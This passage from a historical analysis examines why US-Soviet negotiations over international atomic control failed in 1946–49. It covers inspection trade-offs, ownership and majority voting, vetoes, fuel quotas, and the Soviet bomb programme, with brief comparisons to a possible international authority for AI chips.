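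An agreement has to meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, B must be likely enough to get caught that cheating does not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects the work if it has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the agreement creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, which A can use to reward B.
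- G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment.
- k is the cost of the secret work.
- δ is how much the states value the next round compared with this one.

The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. More thorough inspection raises τ, which raises the left side.

The security requirement protects B by keeping A from learning so much that it would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. In the model, A has an expected gain from exploiting B's openness, and B has an expected gain from expelling the inspectors and arming. The sum of these gains must not exceed the total value the agreement can divide between them. A's expected gain grows as inspection becomes more thorough.

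The transparency requirement thus sets a minimum level of inspection, and the security requirement sets a maximum. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States needed a 70 per cent chance of catching a secret programme, but the Soviet Union could safely allow only enough inspection for a 40 per cent chance. No level of inspection would then satisfy both governments, even if both sincerely wanted an agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off between transparency and security, an agreement is always possible, however tempted the inspected state is to cheat, because it loses nothing by letting inspectors see everything.

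A state can refuse inspectors even when it has no violation to hide, as Coe and Vaynman show in the appendix to their article. When there is no agreement in their model, A already knows that B will arm, and B stays closed only to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict. This fits the fear of bombers well, but the fear about the bomb project less well. The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as B has the weapon, since B gains by showing it. But the Soviet Union kept quiet about its test in August 1949, and Truman announced it the next month, after American aircraft had picked up radioactive dust.

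### Evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It obstructed them mostly at his palaces and at sites belonging to the security office that guarded him, which also had the job of concealing the weapons programmes. Saddam had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

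Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how little Britain had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only because other countries did not know. Britain's concealment of these shortages is the closest parallel to Soviet secrecy about an unfinished bomb.

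A 1951 CIA report concluded that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also reveal more American secrets. So the United States, which had demanded inspection since 1946, had similar worries about inspection of its own territory.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how much of it states would have avoided spending without the trade-off. The Iraqi case is stronger evidence, because captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspectors posed to the regime.

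### The trade-off in 1946

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Baruch Plan, but their model helps explain why inspection was so difficult a part of it. The treaty would have allowed no bombs, so a few hidden ones would have changed the balance of power far more than if each side had kept a hundred. The United States also had no satellites and few agents in the Soviet Union, so it would have had to learn nearly everything from the inspectors. Both facts raised the minimum level of inspection needed.

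The Soviet Union would accept little inspection because it published little about its industry, and the security police were closely involved in running its atomic sites. The American stockpile made it even less willing, since the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose targets for an atomic attack as long as it had atomic bombs. The Soviet demand that prohibition come before inspection therefore had some strategic logic, because destroying the bombs would have made it safer to admit inspectors. But it would also have increased the minimum inspection that the Americans needed, because a secret Soviet bomb would have given a greater advantage against a country that had none.

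International ownership would have eased the problem at the declared plants, which are usually large and few. But the authority would still have seen whatever else was nearby when it searched for hidden plants.

### From refusal to periodic inspection

The Soviet Union at first came close to refusing inspection outright. At a private meeting at the end of July, reported in the Greymouth Evening Star's *Atomic Energy* (1946), Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations.

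On 12 October one of his advisers, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the bomb project. According to the Wilson Center's summary of the letter, he complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification.

The delegates in New York did not change their position at once. On 22 October one of them said that the Soviet Union could easily take part in a world inventory of uranium and thorium, since the state owned its minerals. Others asked whether an international body would conduct the inventory. After some delay, Shils reports, Gromyko replied that national control was sufficient. Six days later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

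Molotov's disarmament proposal to the General Assembly on 29 October had four points, none of which dealt with control. On 7 November he cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking this omission. He suggested adding a fifth point that called for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it on 9 November. His only comment on the point was that inspection of general arms cuts should be separate from atomic inspection, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

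Molotov was answering American criticism, and nothing in his reasoning suggests that he thought inspection would make the Soviet Union safer. The fifth point also did not specify what inspectors could see. But it committed the Soviet Union to a principle that Gromyko had been dismissing a few months earlier.

Turning the principle into a plan took seven more months. Gromyko's amendments of 18 February 1947 called for international "inspection, supervision and management" of existing plants, which seemed to concede the American case for management. On 5 March he denounced management as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and ten days later he revised his amendment. When delegates asked whether inspectors could search for clandestine plants, he said a convention would have to define the scope of inspection.

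The proposals of 11 June 1947 were much more specific. An International Control Commission would have its own multinational staff of inspectors. They could enter any facility for mining, producing or storing atomic materials, check its accounts, and weigh and analyse the materials. They would visit periodically and could also conduct special investigations of suspected violations. The visits did not have to be predictable. Time's *The Magic Mountain* quotes Vyshinsky offering inspectors a Monday, the next Monday and then a Thursday, at five past twelve if they liked.

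Vyshinsky told the General Assembly in September 1947 that the Soviet Union was willing to have strict control but would never accept foreign interference in its atomic plants, according to the press report *Russia Assails U.S. and Britain*. In later discussions, the Soviet delegate ruled out continuous inspection because it would become "supervision and management".

The other two fears, together with the objection to foreign management itself, fit this refusal better than the fear of bombers does. Once an inspector has visited a plant, its location is no longer secret, so a second inspector who stayed for a year would add little to a map of targets. But he would learn much more about how fast the plant was producing, and would have more time to talk to its workers.

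### Why the majority rejected the offer

Experts from Canada, China, France and Britain wrote the majority's assessment. They found that the Soviet scheme would not prevent governments from diverting atomic material, offered no effective way to find secret plants, and did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also objected to the demand that prohibition come first.

The most serious weakness concerned secret plants. In September 1947 Gromyko told the British that inspectors would normally visit only declared plants. Special investigations could follow if a government's reports looked suspicious, if its accounts did not match its stocks, or if inspectors reported suspicious activity. Shils asked how inspectors who saw only declared plants could ever suspect that an undeclared one existed.

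Material accounts were not a reliable safeguard even at the declared plants, because engineers could not determine exactly how much material a plant should yield. If a plant processed 600 kilograms of plutonium and its measurements were off by 1 per cent, 6 kilograms could disappear unnoticed, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained. A government could also remove material between inspections. According to a United Nations record, a delegate answering Vyshinsky at the General Assembly in November 1949 maintained that only international management could ensure that nations did not secretly withdraw dangerous amounts.

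The majority's second report narrowed the range of aerial surveys and of searches for suspected secret plants, which Shils considered its most substantial effort to meet Soviet concerns. The two sides never worked out how much searching would have been enough.

### Goldschmidt's doubts

Goldschmidt helped write the experts' assessment for France, but his first reaction to the Soviet plan had been warmer. The day after Gromyko presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. Nearly forty years later, he wondered whether he had helped kill a unique opportunity.

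Goldschmidt had the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 in mind. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept periodic inspection of their nuclear facilities. By February 1986, 127 such states had joined, accepting much the same arrangement that he and his colleagues had called "completely unrealistic". The Soviet offer even included uranium mines, which the later inspections left out. Goldschmidt did not think either power would have given up the bomb in 1948. He thought that, at best, well-advanced talks might have led to an early treaty that left two powers with small arsenals. He also conceded the Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it.

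The comparison supports the 1947 plan less than it seems to. A small state that cheats on the Non-Proliferation Treaty still faces powers with nuclear weapons, whereas in a world without such weapons the first state to cheat would have had a monopoly. Periodic inspection has also failed in the way the majority predicted. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared facilities, yet concealed much of its nuclear programme until after the Gulf War. Goldschmidt's case is stronger as a criticism of the negotiators, who never treated the Soviet plan as a basis for discussion and so never found out whether the special investigations could be made more useful.

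### On-site inspection in 1987

The Soviet Union eventually accepted foreign inspectors at military sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites could not reliably track them and the treaty needed inspection on the ground.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets refused because they believed the Americans would use the visits to learn the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes.

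From 1986 the Americans worked on a narrower scheme, in which inspectors would have access to one missile production facility. A sensor there would check whether each missile leaving the plant was of the banned type. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, but this sensor would not reveal the design of permitted missiles. The Americans accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The final treaty stationed American inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors at one in Utah. Soviet delegates had ruled out a continuous presence forty years earlier, although these inspectors stayed mostly outside the gates.

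According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership had also come to believe that the armed forces were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that visits might embarrass the military but would barely affect the balance of power.

By 1987, the Soviet Union had much less reason to fear inspectors than it had in 1946. Satellites had been photographing its factories and bases since the early 1960s, so inspectors could reveal few new targets. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles could not have decided a war. Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening censorship, so a small group of foreigners outside a factory threatened his government much less than it would have threatened Stalin's. None of these conditions existed in 1946, so the treaty shows that Soviet resistance to inspectors could change, but not that better negotiators could have overcome it under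 Stalin. The Soviet Union also did not agree in 1987 to let inspectors search the whole country for hidden plants, which the Baruch Plan had required and a chip authority would probably require too.

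## Who would control the owner: votes, quotas and sovereignty

In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let inspectors into its atomic plants, but it never offered to give up ownership of them. An inspector who finds no violation writes a report and leaves, whereas an owner makes daily decisions about a plant and can harm the host country without accusing it of anything.

Gromyko made this case to the Security Council on 5 March 1947, in his *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council* (1947; UN document S/P.V. 115). According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), he said that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. He expected the authority to have a majority that might make one-sided decisions. The Soviet people could not count on that majority's "benevolent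 attitude", he argued, so the Soviet Union could not let the authority decide the fate of its economy. He also mocked international management, saying it would logically end with countries splitting the profits in proportion to their shares.

His argument needs four premises:

1. Whoever owns the plants decides where to build them, who gets the power and who may do research.
2. The authority would make these decisions by majority, and no member could veto them.
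3. The majority would follow the United States.
4. Atomic energy would be important enough for hostile decisions to do the Soviet economy serious harm.

If all four are true, joining would have put part of the Soviet economy under the control of its main rival. In November 1948, Kuzma Kiselev of Byelorussia told the General Assembly that the plan amounted to an international trust (a business monopoly) under American control.

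### Whether an owner needs more discretion than an inspector

Inspectors use judgement when they choose which site to visit or decide whether a gap in the accounts is suspicious, but they are trying to establish a fact, and later evidence can show that they were wrong. An owner has to decide whether the next reactor should go to the Urals or to Brazil, which no evidence can settle. It also has to choose how many plants to build, what to charge for the power and which scientists may use the large reactors, and usually some member loses by the choice.

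Under international ownership, the authority would have had less need to judge governments' intentions, the task that had turned the consultants against inspection. But it would have had to make more decisions about who got what. A state that expected the authority to be unfriendly would have been worse off, because it would have faced allocation decisions constantly, whereas accusations might be rare.

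The American plan offered some protection through its "strategic balance", which would have spread dangerous plants among nations, but somebody would still have had to judge when the balance was right. Hector McNeil, a minister at the British Foreign Office, told the General Assembly on 4 November 1948 that the Commission had yet to work out exactly what ownership meant. According to the United Nations record, he said that the agency would own things in the name of all the United Nations, with strict limits on how it used its right of ownership.

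At the same meeting, the Yugoslav delegate, Ristić, said that the majority's plan would let the agency study military uses of atomic energy, while the Soviet proposal would ban such work for everyone and leave states free to do other atomic research. The consultants had wanted the agency to understand weapons so that it could recognise new ways of making them. To Moscow, this meant that a body it did not control would have the world's only lawful weapons research programme.

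### Whether the majority was fixed

The Commission's votes support Gromyko's prediction. The Soviet Union had only one ally in December 1946 and only one in May 1948, even though all six governments in the rotating seats had been replaced in between. In 1949, the General Assembly backed the majority's position by 49 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions.

These governments may simply have agreed with the United States about atomic control. An account given that day by the Polish delegate, Juliusz Katz-Suchy, suggests that the majority Ristić called "automatic" did not always follow the Americans. Katz-Suchy said the United States had used a Canadian resolution to try to dissolve the Commission and pass the problem to six governments. By his account, most members of the Assembly's First Committee objected strongly, and the sponsors had to add a paragraph, which he thought meaningless, telling the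 Commission to resume work.

Some governments that supported the majority's reports objected to international ownership. El Salvador's delegate approved the reports in principle but shared South Africa's criticisms of the ownership proposals, according to a United Nations record of the First Committee. He said Salvadoran law would not allow the transfer of every mineral containing atomic elements, since some might have other important uses.

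Votes on the principles of a treaty also do not reliably predict votes on where to put a reactor. Canada had uranium to sell, and so did Belgium, which controlled the rich mines of the Congo. Britain wanted its own plants, which the United States had declined to help it build. These governments would probably have quarrelled with Washington over prices and sites, and the Soviet Union might sometimes have been on the winning side.

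But it could not have relied on this in a dispute that mattered to the Americans. The premise that the majority would be hostile is therefore sound for conflicts between the two blocs but exaggerated for ordinary business.

Even a balanced board might not have been enough, because the authority's staff would have run the plants. Katz-Suchy quoted Baruch's proposal that the authority recruit staff for "proven competence" and, as far as possible, internationally. Katz-Suchy concluded that competent technicians would naturally be Americans. He was mostly right about the first few years, since hardly anyone outside the United States, Britain and Canada had experience of such plants. The authority could have trained others, but until it did, American managers would have made many decisions without a vote.

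### The British and Canadian replies

McNeil said that the Soviet side was prejudging the agency, because the Commission had not yet discussed its direction, composition and organisation. He said Britain would not let one national authority control it and would reject any final plan that failed to share burdens and benefits equally. This was a reasonable promise about British interests, but it gave the Soviet Union no way to protect its own interests if Britain and the United States agreed with each other.

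The Canadian delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, pointed to a procedural safeguard. On 10 March 1947, five days after Gromyko's speech, the Security Council had resolved that approval of any part of the plan was preliminary, and that a government's final acceptance of one part would depend on its accepting the whole. The Soviet Union could therefore have endorsed ownership provisionally and still refused to sign if it later objected to the voting rules.

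McNaughton was right about the law, but Moscow had no text of those rules to judge. The United Nations' *Continuation of the discussion on the reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* records that the Swedish delegate, Sandler, told the First Committee that the only draft convention came from the minority. India wanted the Commission to draft a treaty at once. McNaughton opposed this because, without political agreement, the majority would have to vote its own terms through, which would harden the two positions. The majority would not write the treaty until the Soviet Union agreed in principle, so the Soviet Union was being asked to agree to an owner without knowing who would control it.

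### Vyshinsky's legal and economic objections

Vyshinsky raised three objections to international ownership in 1948. The strategic one was that inspectors might compile a map of targets. The legal one was that the plan was "designed to deny the sovereignty of States". He said an agency that owned plants and ore would have the same rights as a private owner.

McNeil accepted that the plan infringed sovereignty, but said that the infringement was narrow, that no effective control could avoid it, and that Britain was ready for a new definition of national sovereignty. He thought international cooperation required giving up some sovereign rights. He asked the Soviet delegation to suggest another approach if it had one, and offered to put the subject on the agenda of the coming talks among the six governments.

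This answers the legal objection fairly well, because every treaty restricts what a state may do. The Soviet Union had accepted foreign inspectors in principle, which also limited its sovereignty. It could still object to how much authority it would transfer and who would receive it, which brings the argument back to the majority.

Vyshinsky's economic objection was that the agency "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries". He relied heavily on a new book by the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who argued that the plan would hold back atomic energy in the Soviet Union and work to its disadvantage in the early stages. McNeil replied that neither man had explained how the United States could do this, unless they were claiming without evidence that it would control the agency. McNeil had identified the objection's premise, American control of the agency, but he did not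 refute it.

McNaughton offered Canada as a counterexample. Canada had large uranium deposits and specially skilled engineers, yet believed it would gain more from international development than from developing the deposits alone. McNeil added that one nation, not necessarily the Soviet Union, might have to give more than another for a time, but that the return could be a second industrial revolution. Canada's example shows that an owner of valuable ore could rationally join, but Canada expected its friends to run the agency.

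"Paralyse" was a great exaggeration in 1948, when the Soviet economy ran mainly on coal. The danger would have come later, because even the safe, nationally run reactors would have depended on the authority's dangerous plants for fuel. A majority could have limited atomic power everywhere by limiting those plants.

Even without a hostile motive, a cautious majority might have voted to build dangerous plants slowly, because fewer plants would have meant fewer for a government to seize. Slow building would have made little difference to members with plenty of cheap fuel, but it would have hurt a country that needed the power.

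### India's objection about oil

Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, who led India's delegation, said that India could not agree to international ownership of raw materials for atomic energy while oil and other materials stayed in private hands without any international control. Her objection had nothing to do with the American majority. India had large deposits of thorium, and under the plan it would have lost control of this future fuel while countries and companies with oil kept control of theirs.

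Defenders of the plan could answer that nobody can make an atomic bomb from oil. This justifies controlling uranium and thorium, but not necessarily owning them, and Pandit argued that full inspection and control of production would be enough. The consultants had rejected that approach, but their case was weaker for thorium, which could not be used to make bombs without uranium.

India proposed that the Assembly approve the Commission's findings only "in substance", as the United Nations' *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) shows. McNaughton replied that the extra words would make the findings less definite, and that governments could object later anyway. He did not answer India's comparison with oil. Better voting rules would not have resolved India's complaint, which was that the plan treated one kind of natural wealth differently from another.

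### The veto over punishment and the veto over management

The dispute over the veto involved two separate powers. A permanent member could already block punishment in the Security Council, but nobody had yet created a power to block the agency's daily decisions on inspection, building or allocation.

Under the proposals in the Commission's first report, no government could use a veto to obstruct the agency's work or to escape the consequences of a wilful breach. The agency would report serious violations at once to the parties to the treaty, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

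Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto over punishment. He told the Council on 5 March that only the Council should deal with violators, and recalled that Roosevelt and Churchill had originally proposed the rule of unanimity among the great powers. He asked what use there was in talking about cooperation if people now doubted that rule.

The Soviet side did not claim a veto over daily work. Molotov had said in December 1946 that the veto would not apply inside the control commissions. Katz-Suchy repeated in 1948 that unanimity belonged only in the Security Council, and he denied that opponents of the Baruch Plan wanted a veto over all the agency's decisions.

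This helps explain why Moscow found inspection easier to accept than ownership. Once it had agreed to an agency without a veto, it could limit the damage from being outvoted only by limiting the agency's powers. Inspectors could embarrass the Soviet government, but the Security Council, where it had a veto, would decide what happened next. An agency that owned the plants could deny the Soviet Union a reactor by a simple majority, without going to the Council.

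Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto over punishment hardly mattered once a great power had broken the treaty. If the Soviet Union seized the authority's plants and began making bombs, other governments would have to decide whether to fight, and neither a Council vote nor a Soviet veto could determine their choice. Acheson thought Baruch's language about certain punishment added nothing useful and made a Soviet refusal more likely.

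Their argument is convincing for a breach as serious as that, but much less so for small ones. Nobody would go to war over a laboratory keeping a few grams too much plutonium, but a majority might impose economic penalties that a veto could have prevented. Katz-Suchy warned that the United States could arrange sanctions over insignificant steps that the majority chose to call serious. A formal decision might also have helped Washington bring reluctant allies into a larger conflict. Baruch could have given up the clause without weakening deterrence much, but the Soviet Union had some reason to care about it.

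### Quotas

Quotas of materials, fuel or plants would have limited the owner's discretion. If the treaty had promised the Soviet Union 20 per cent of the fuel, the majority could not have used a quarrel over Berlin as a reason to cut its share to 5 per cent. Vyshinsky told the General Assembly in 1948 that quotas would distribute atomic materials fairly and make international ownership unnecessary. He complained that the Commission had neglected the subject, and said that solving it "would permit us to escape from the deadlock". McNeil called it a difficult question but offered to put it on the agenda of the six governments.

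Soviet instructions from the same month were much less hopeful. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), which somebody marked "approved" by hand, told the delegation not to refuse a discussion. But the delegates were to treat it as exploratory, find out what the other powers wanted, and avoid committing the Soviet Union to quotas. The directive gave several reasons:

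- Quotas made no sense before a ban on atomic weapons, because they did not restrict military use.
- A quota system would give the Americans and British an excuse to demand an international control body. While they had bombs and there was no ban, they would certainly turn that body into a tool against the Soviet Union.
- Quotas would not get rid of the body's ownership rights, so it was a mistake to regard them as a weapon against the ownership plan.
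- Talk of quotas would distract people from prohibition.

The directive is dated only by month, so it may have been written after Vyshinsky's speech to correct him, or he may have already known that quotas were only a talking point. Either way, it is a strong reason to doubt that a generous quota would have ended the deadlock in November 1948. It is weaker evidence about March 1947, when the Soviet Union was further from a bomb.

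The directive was right that a quota leaves the owner in place, and that owner still decides how much to produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authority produced 100 units of fuel a year and the Soviet Union was entitled to 20 per cent, or 20 units. If the majority then voted to halve production on safety grounds, the Soviet Union would receive 10 units, even though its quota was still 20 per cent.

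A quota can also hold a latecomer down for a different reason. Suppose the Soviet Union could make only 5 units on its own at first, but 30 after ten years. A quota of 20 percent would be very valuable in the first year, when it would provide 20 units out of a total of 100. But if total output had risen to only 120 by the tenth year, the Soviet share would be 24 units. The Soviet Union could have made 30 alone, and the treaty would forbid it to produce the other 6.

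Much would therefore depend on how the treaty set the shares and who could change them. Shares based on existing plants would have given nearly everything to the United States in 1948, while shares based on population would have favoured India and China. If changing a share required every great power's consent, the majority could not take the Soviet share away, but the United States could block an increase in it.

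Japan had already experienced this with warships. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed it three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. The ratio protected Japan from an American building programme that it could not have matched. As Japan's ambitions grew, its naval officers came to see the ratio as a humiliation, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

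A quota of AI chips would also leave open which chips each member received, and chips differ in quality far more than reactor fuel does. A treaty could guarantee China 20 per cent of the chip authority's output and still let the majority decide which members received the newest chips first.

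## The alternative of catching up alone

The Soviet complaints about stages, inspectors and majority voting had substance, but a government can raise sound objections to a treaty it would never have signed anyway. The Soviet Union had an alternative to every version of the American plan, which was to build its own bomb. It had been trying to do that at full speed for almost ten months when Baruch presented the plan in June 1946.

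### The Soviet bomb programme

In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* says that Stalin ordered research on a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge over the following months. The project was small, and Kurchatov struggled to recruit people in the middle of the war and doubted that the work was a good use of them. As late as May 1945, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more staff.

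Soviet spies sent Moscow a British report on the bomb's feasibility in 1941 and details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos later in the war. So Stalin knew about the American project before Truman hinted at it in July 1945, but Holloway thinks Hiroshima still shocked him. Two weeks later, on 20 August, he set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the west of the country.

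The biggest worry was uranium, because in August 1945 nobody in the programme knew where enough of it would come from. Soviet scientists searching Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1946 the Soviets learned of large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

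The first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946. Kurchatov had aimed to have bombs in 1947, but Beria had to tell Stalin that the programme would miss that date, and it later missed others. Trouble with plutonium production closed a reactor for a year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, and Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the programme a year or two.

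The first Soviet bomb test came about two years later than Kurchatov had first scheduled, though it seemed alarmingly early in Washington. His schedule matters more to the 1946 decision than the actual test date, because Stalin then had reason to think he was a year or two from a bomb and would have compared the American offer with that prospect.

### American estimates

American guesses about when the Soviets would have a bomb varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the government, thought in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, told Congress that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). Groves had a low opinion of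 Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, he wrote that Russia used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils.

The official estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, which became part of the CIA in 1947. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that these estimates became more precise and less accurate over time.

| Date of estimate | When analysts expected the first Soviet bomb |
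|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last of these came three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

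The error came mainly from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, containing 50 per cent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. The analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could have, and trusted that estimate over newer evidence that contradicted it.

Some of that evidence was very good. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was sending very pure calcium to the Soviet Union. Chemists could use it to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. Shipments soon reached 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. According to Steury, this was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts recognised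 that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but dismissed the possibility because they thought the Soviets lacked the ore to run them.

They treated signs of a plutonium plant in much the same way. In a mid-1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive, they noted that the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. They suggested that the Soviets might have built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

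The American project was a better timetable for the Soviet bomb than Steury allows. He also blames the analysts for relying on it, since the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after starting that reactor, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet reactor had actually started in December 1946, and 31 months from then is July 1949, a few weeks before the real test. The analysts' worst case was nearly right, but they moved away from it by adding years for a uranium shortage that the Soviets were overcoming.

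One accurate report may have made the estimates worse, because a programme could disappoint Stalin and still be years ahead of what the CIA expected. In July 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* told Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This fits Holloway's account of the missed dates.

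The estimates probably affected how Americans saw their own offer. Groves sat on the committee that commissioned the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A plan that might put atomic plants on Soviet soil within ten years was generous if the Soviet Union needed twenty years to build a bomb, but if it needed only two, the plan would have required it to stop just before it succeeded.

### Whether Stalin would have refused any terms

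The American embassy in Moscow doubted that the Soviet Union would agree. On 28 April 1946, weeks before Baruch presented his plan, Smith cabled that the Soviets were "probably confident that they can safely await the moment" when they would have atomic weapons of their own. He thought they also knew that the American system of government would not let Washington use its temporary lead to force them into an agreement. He did not rule out a reluctant acceptance if some pressing national interest required it, but he found it hard to see what that interest could be.

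That October, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev made a similar point in private, telling Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his government was not interested in the American proposals. It wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Lindsay concluded that even a halt in American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection.

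The remark is valuable because such private exchanges were rarely written down, but Lindsay read a great deal into one conversation. He reported it to Baruch on 21 October 1946. Within three weeks Stalin had publicly endorsed strict international control and approved Molotov's idea of proposing inspection bodies. This may have been only a change of tactics, but it went further than anything Sobolev had allowed for.

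Forty years later, Gromyko said that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added, in a sentence the Wilson Center also quotes, that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". That sounds like a reason for the refusal. If so, Stalin refused partly because he did not believe the American offer, and we cannot tell from Gromyko's testimony what Stalin would have done with an offer he believed. Gromyko was also recalling the views of a man who gave his diplomats little freedom and did not necessarily explain himself to them.

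Holloway's opinion carries more weight because he changed his mind. He told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that when he began *Stalin and the Bomb*, he largely agreed with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb. Bohr hoped that governments would see the bomb as a common threat and cooperate. By the end of the book, Holloway no longer agreed. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though an honest conversation at Potsdam might have left less bitterness.

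Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, also describe Stalin as having little interest in a bargain. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on their work and Holloway's, conclude that he was unlikely to agree to any form of international control. He did not seem to fear the bomb's destructiveness or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. He saw scientific exchange as a way to get information from the Americans.

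The talks were useful to Stalin even if he had no intention of signing. Holloway describes two priorities in Soviet policy after Hiroshima, building the bomb quickly and stopping the United States from gaining any diplomatic advantage from its monopoly. Gromyko's draft helped with the second because a ban on the bomb sounded reasonable, and it did not hinder the first because it allowed the plants to keep running. The Soviet delegation could believe everything it said about American control of the authority and still be using the talks to gain time.

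### The offers that nobody made

The case against Stalin is weaker because the United States never offered him better terms to reject. Holloway says that between Hiroshima and June 1946, Moscow and Washington held talks only on setting up the UN commission, not on the substance of atomic control. Once talks on control began, American officials disagreed about the veto, but according to the Department of Energy, they did not consider concessions on the authority itself or on the stages.

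Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and other policymakers thought it important that the Soviet Union be blamed if the negotiations collapsed. They describe Baruch's team as committed only to an agreement that required no substantial compromise from the United States.

Washington tried at least once to reach Stalin directly. On 20 November 1946 the deputy foreign minister, Dekanozov (1946), informed Stalin that Ambassador Smith wanted to see him to report on conversations with Truman and take back Stalin's views on atomic control. Smith had stressed that the question was very important to Truman. Dekanozov told Smith that Stalin was on holiday. The approach weakens any claim that Washington never tried to talk to Stalin, but Smith was requesting a meeting, not offering a date for handing over Oak Ridge.

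Better terms might have made no difference. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only radically different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as the Soviet Union accepting a junior position in the world or having fewer conflicts with the United States in Europe and Asia. They also mention the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If Zubok is right, much of the refusal was due to Stalin himself rather than to the Soviet Union's position as a lagging power.

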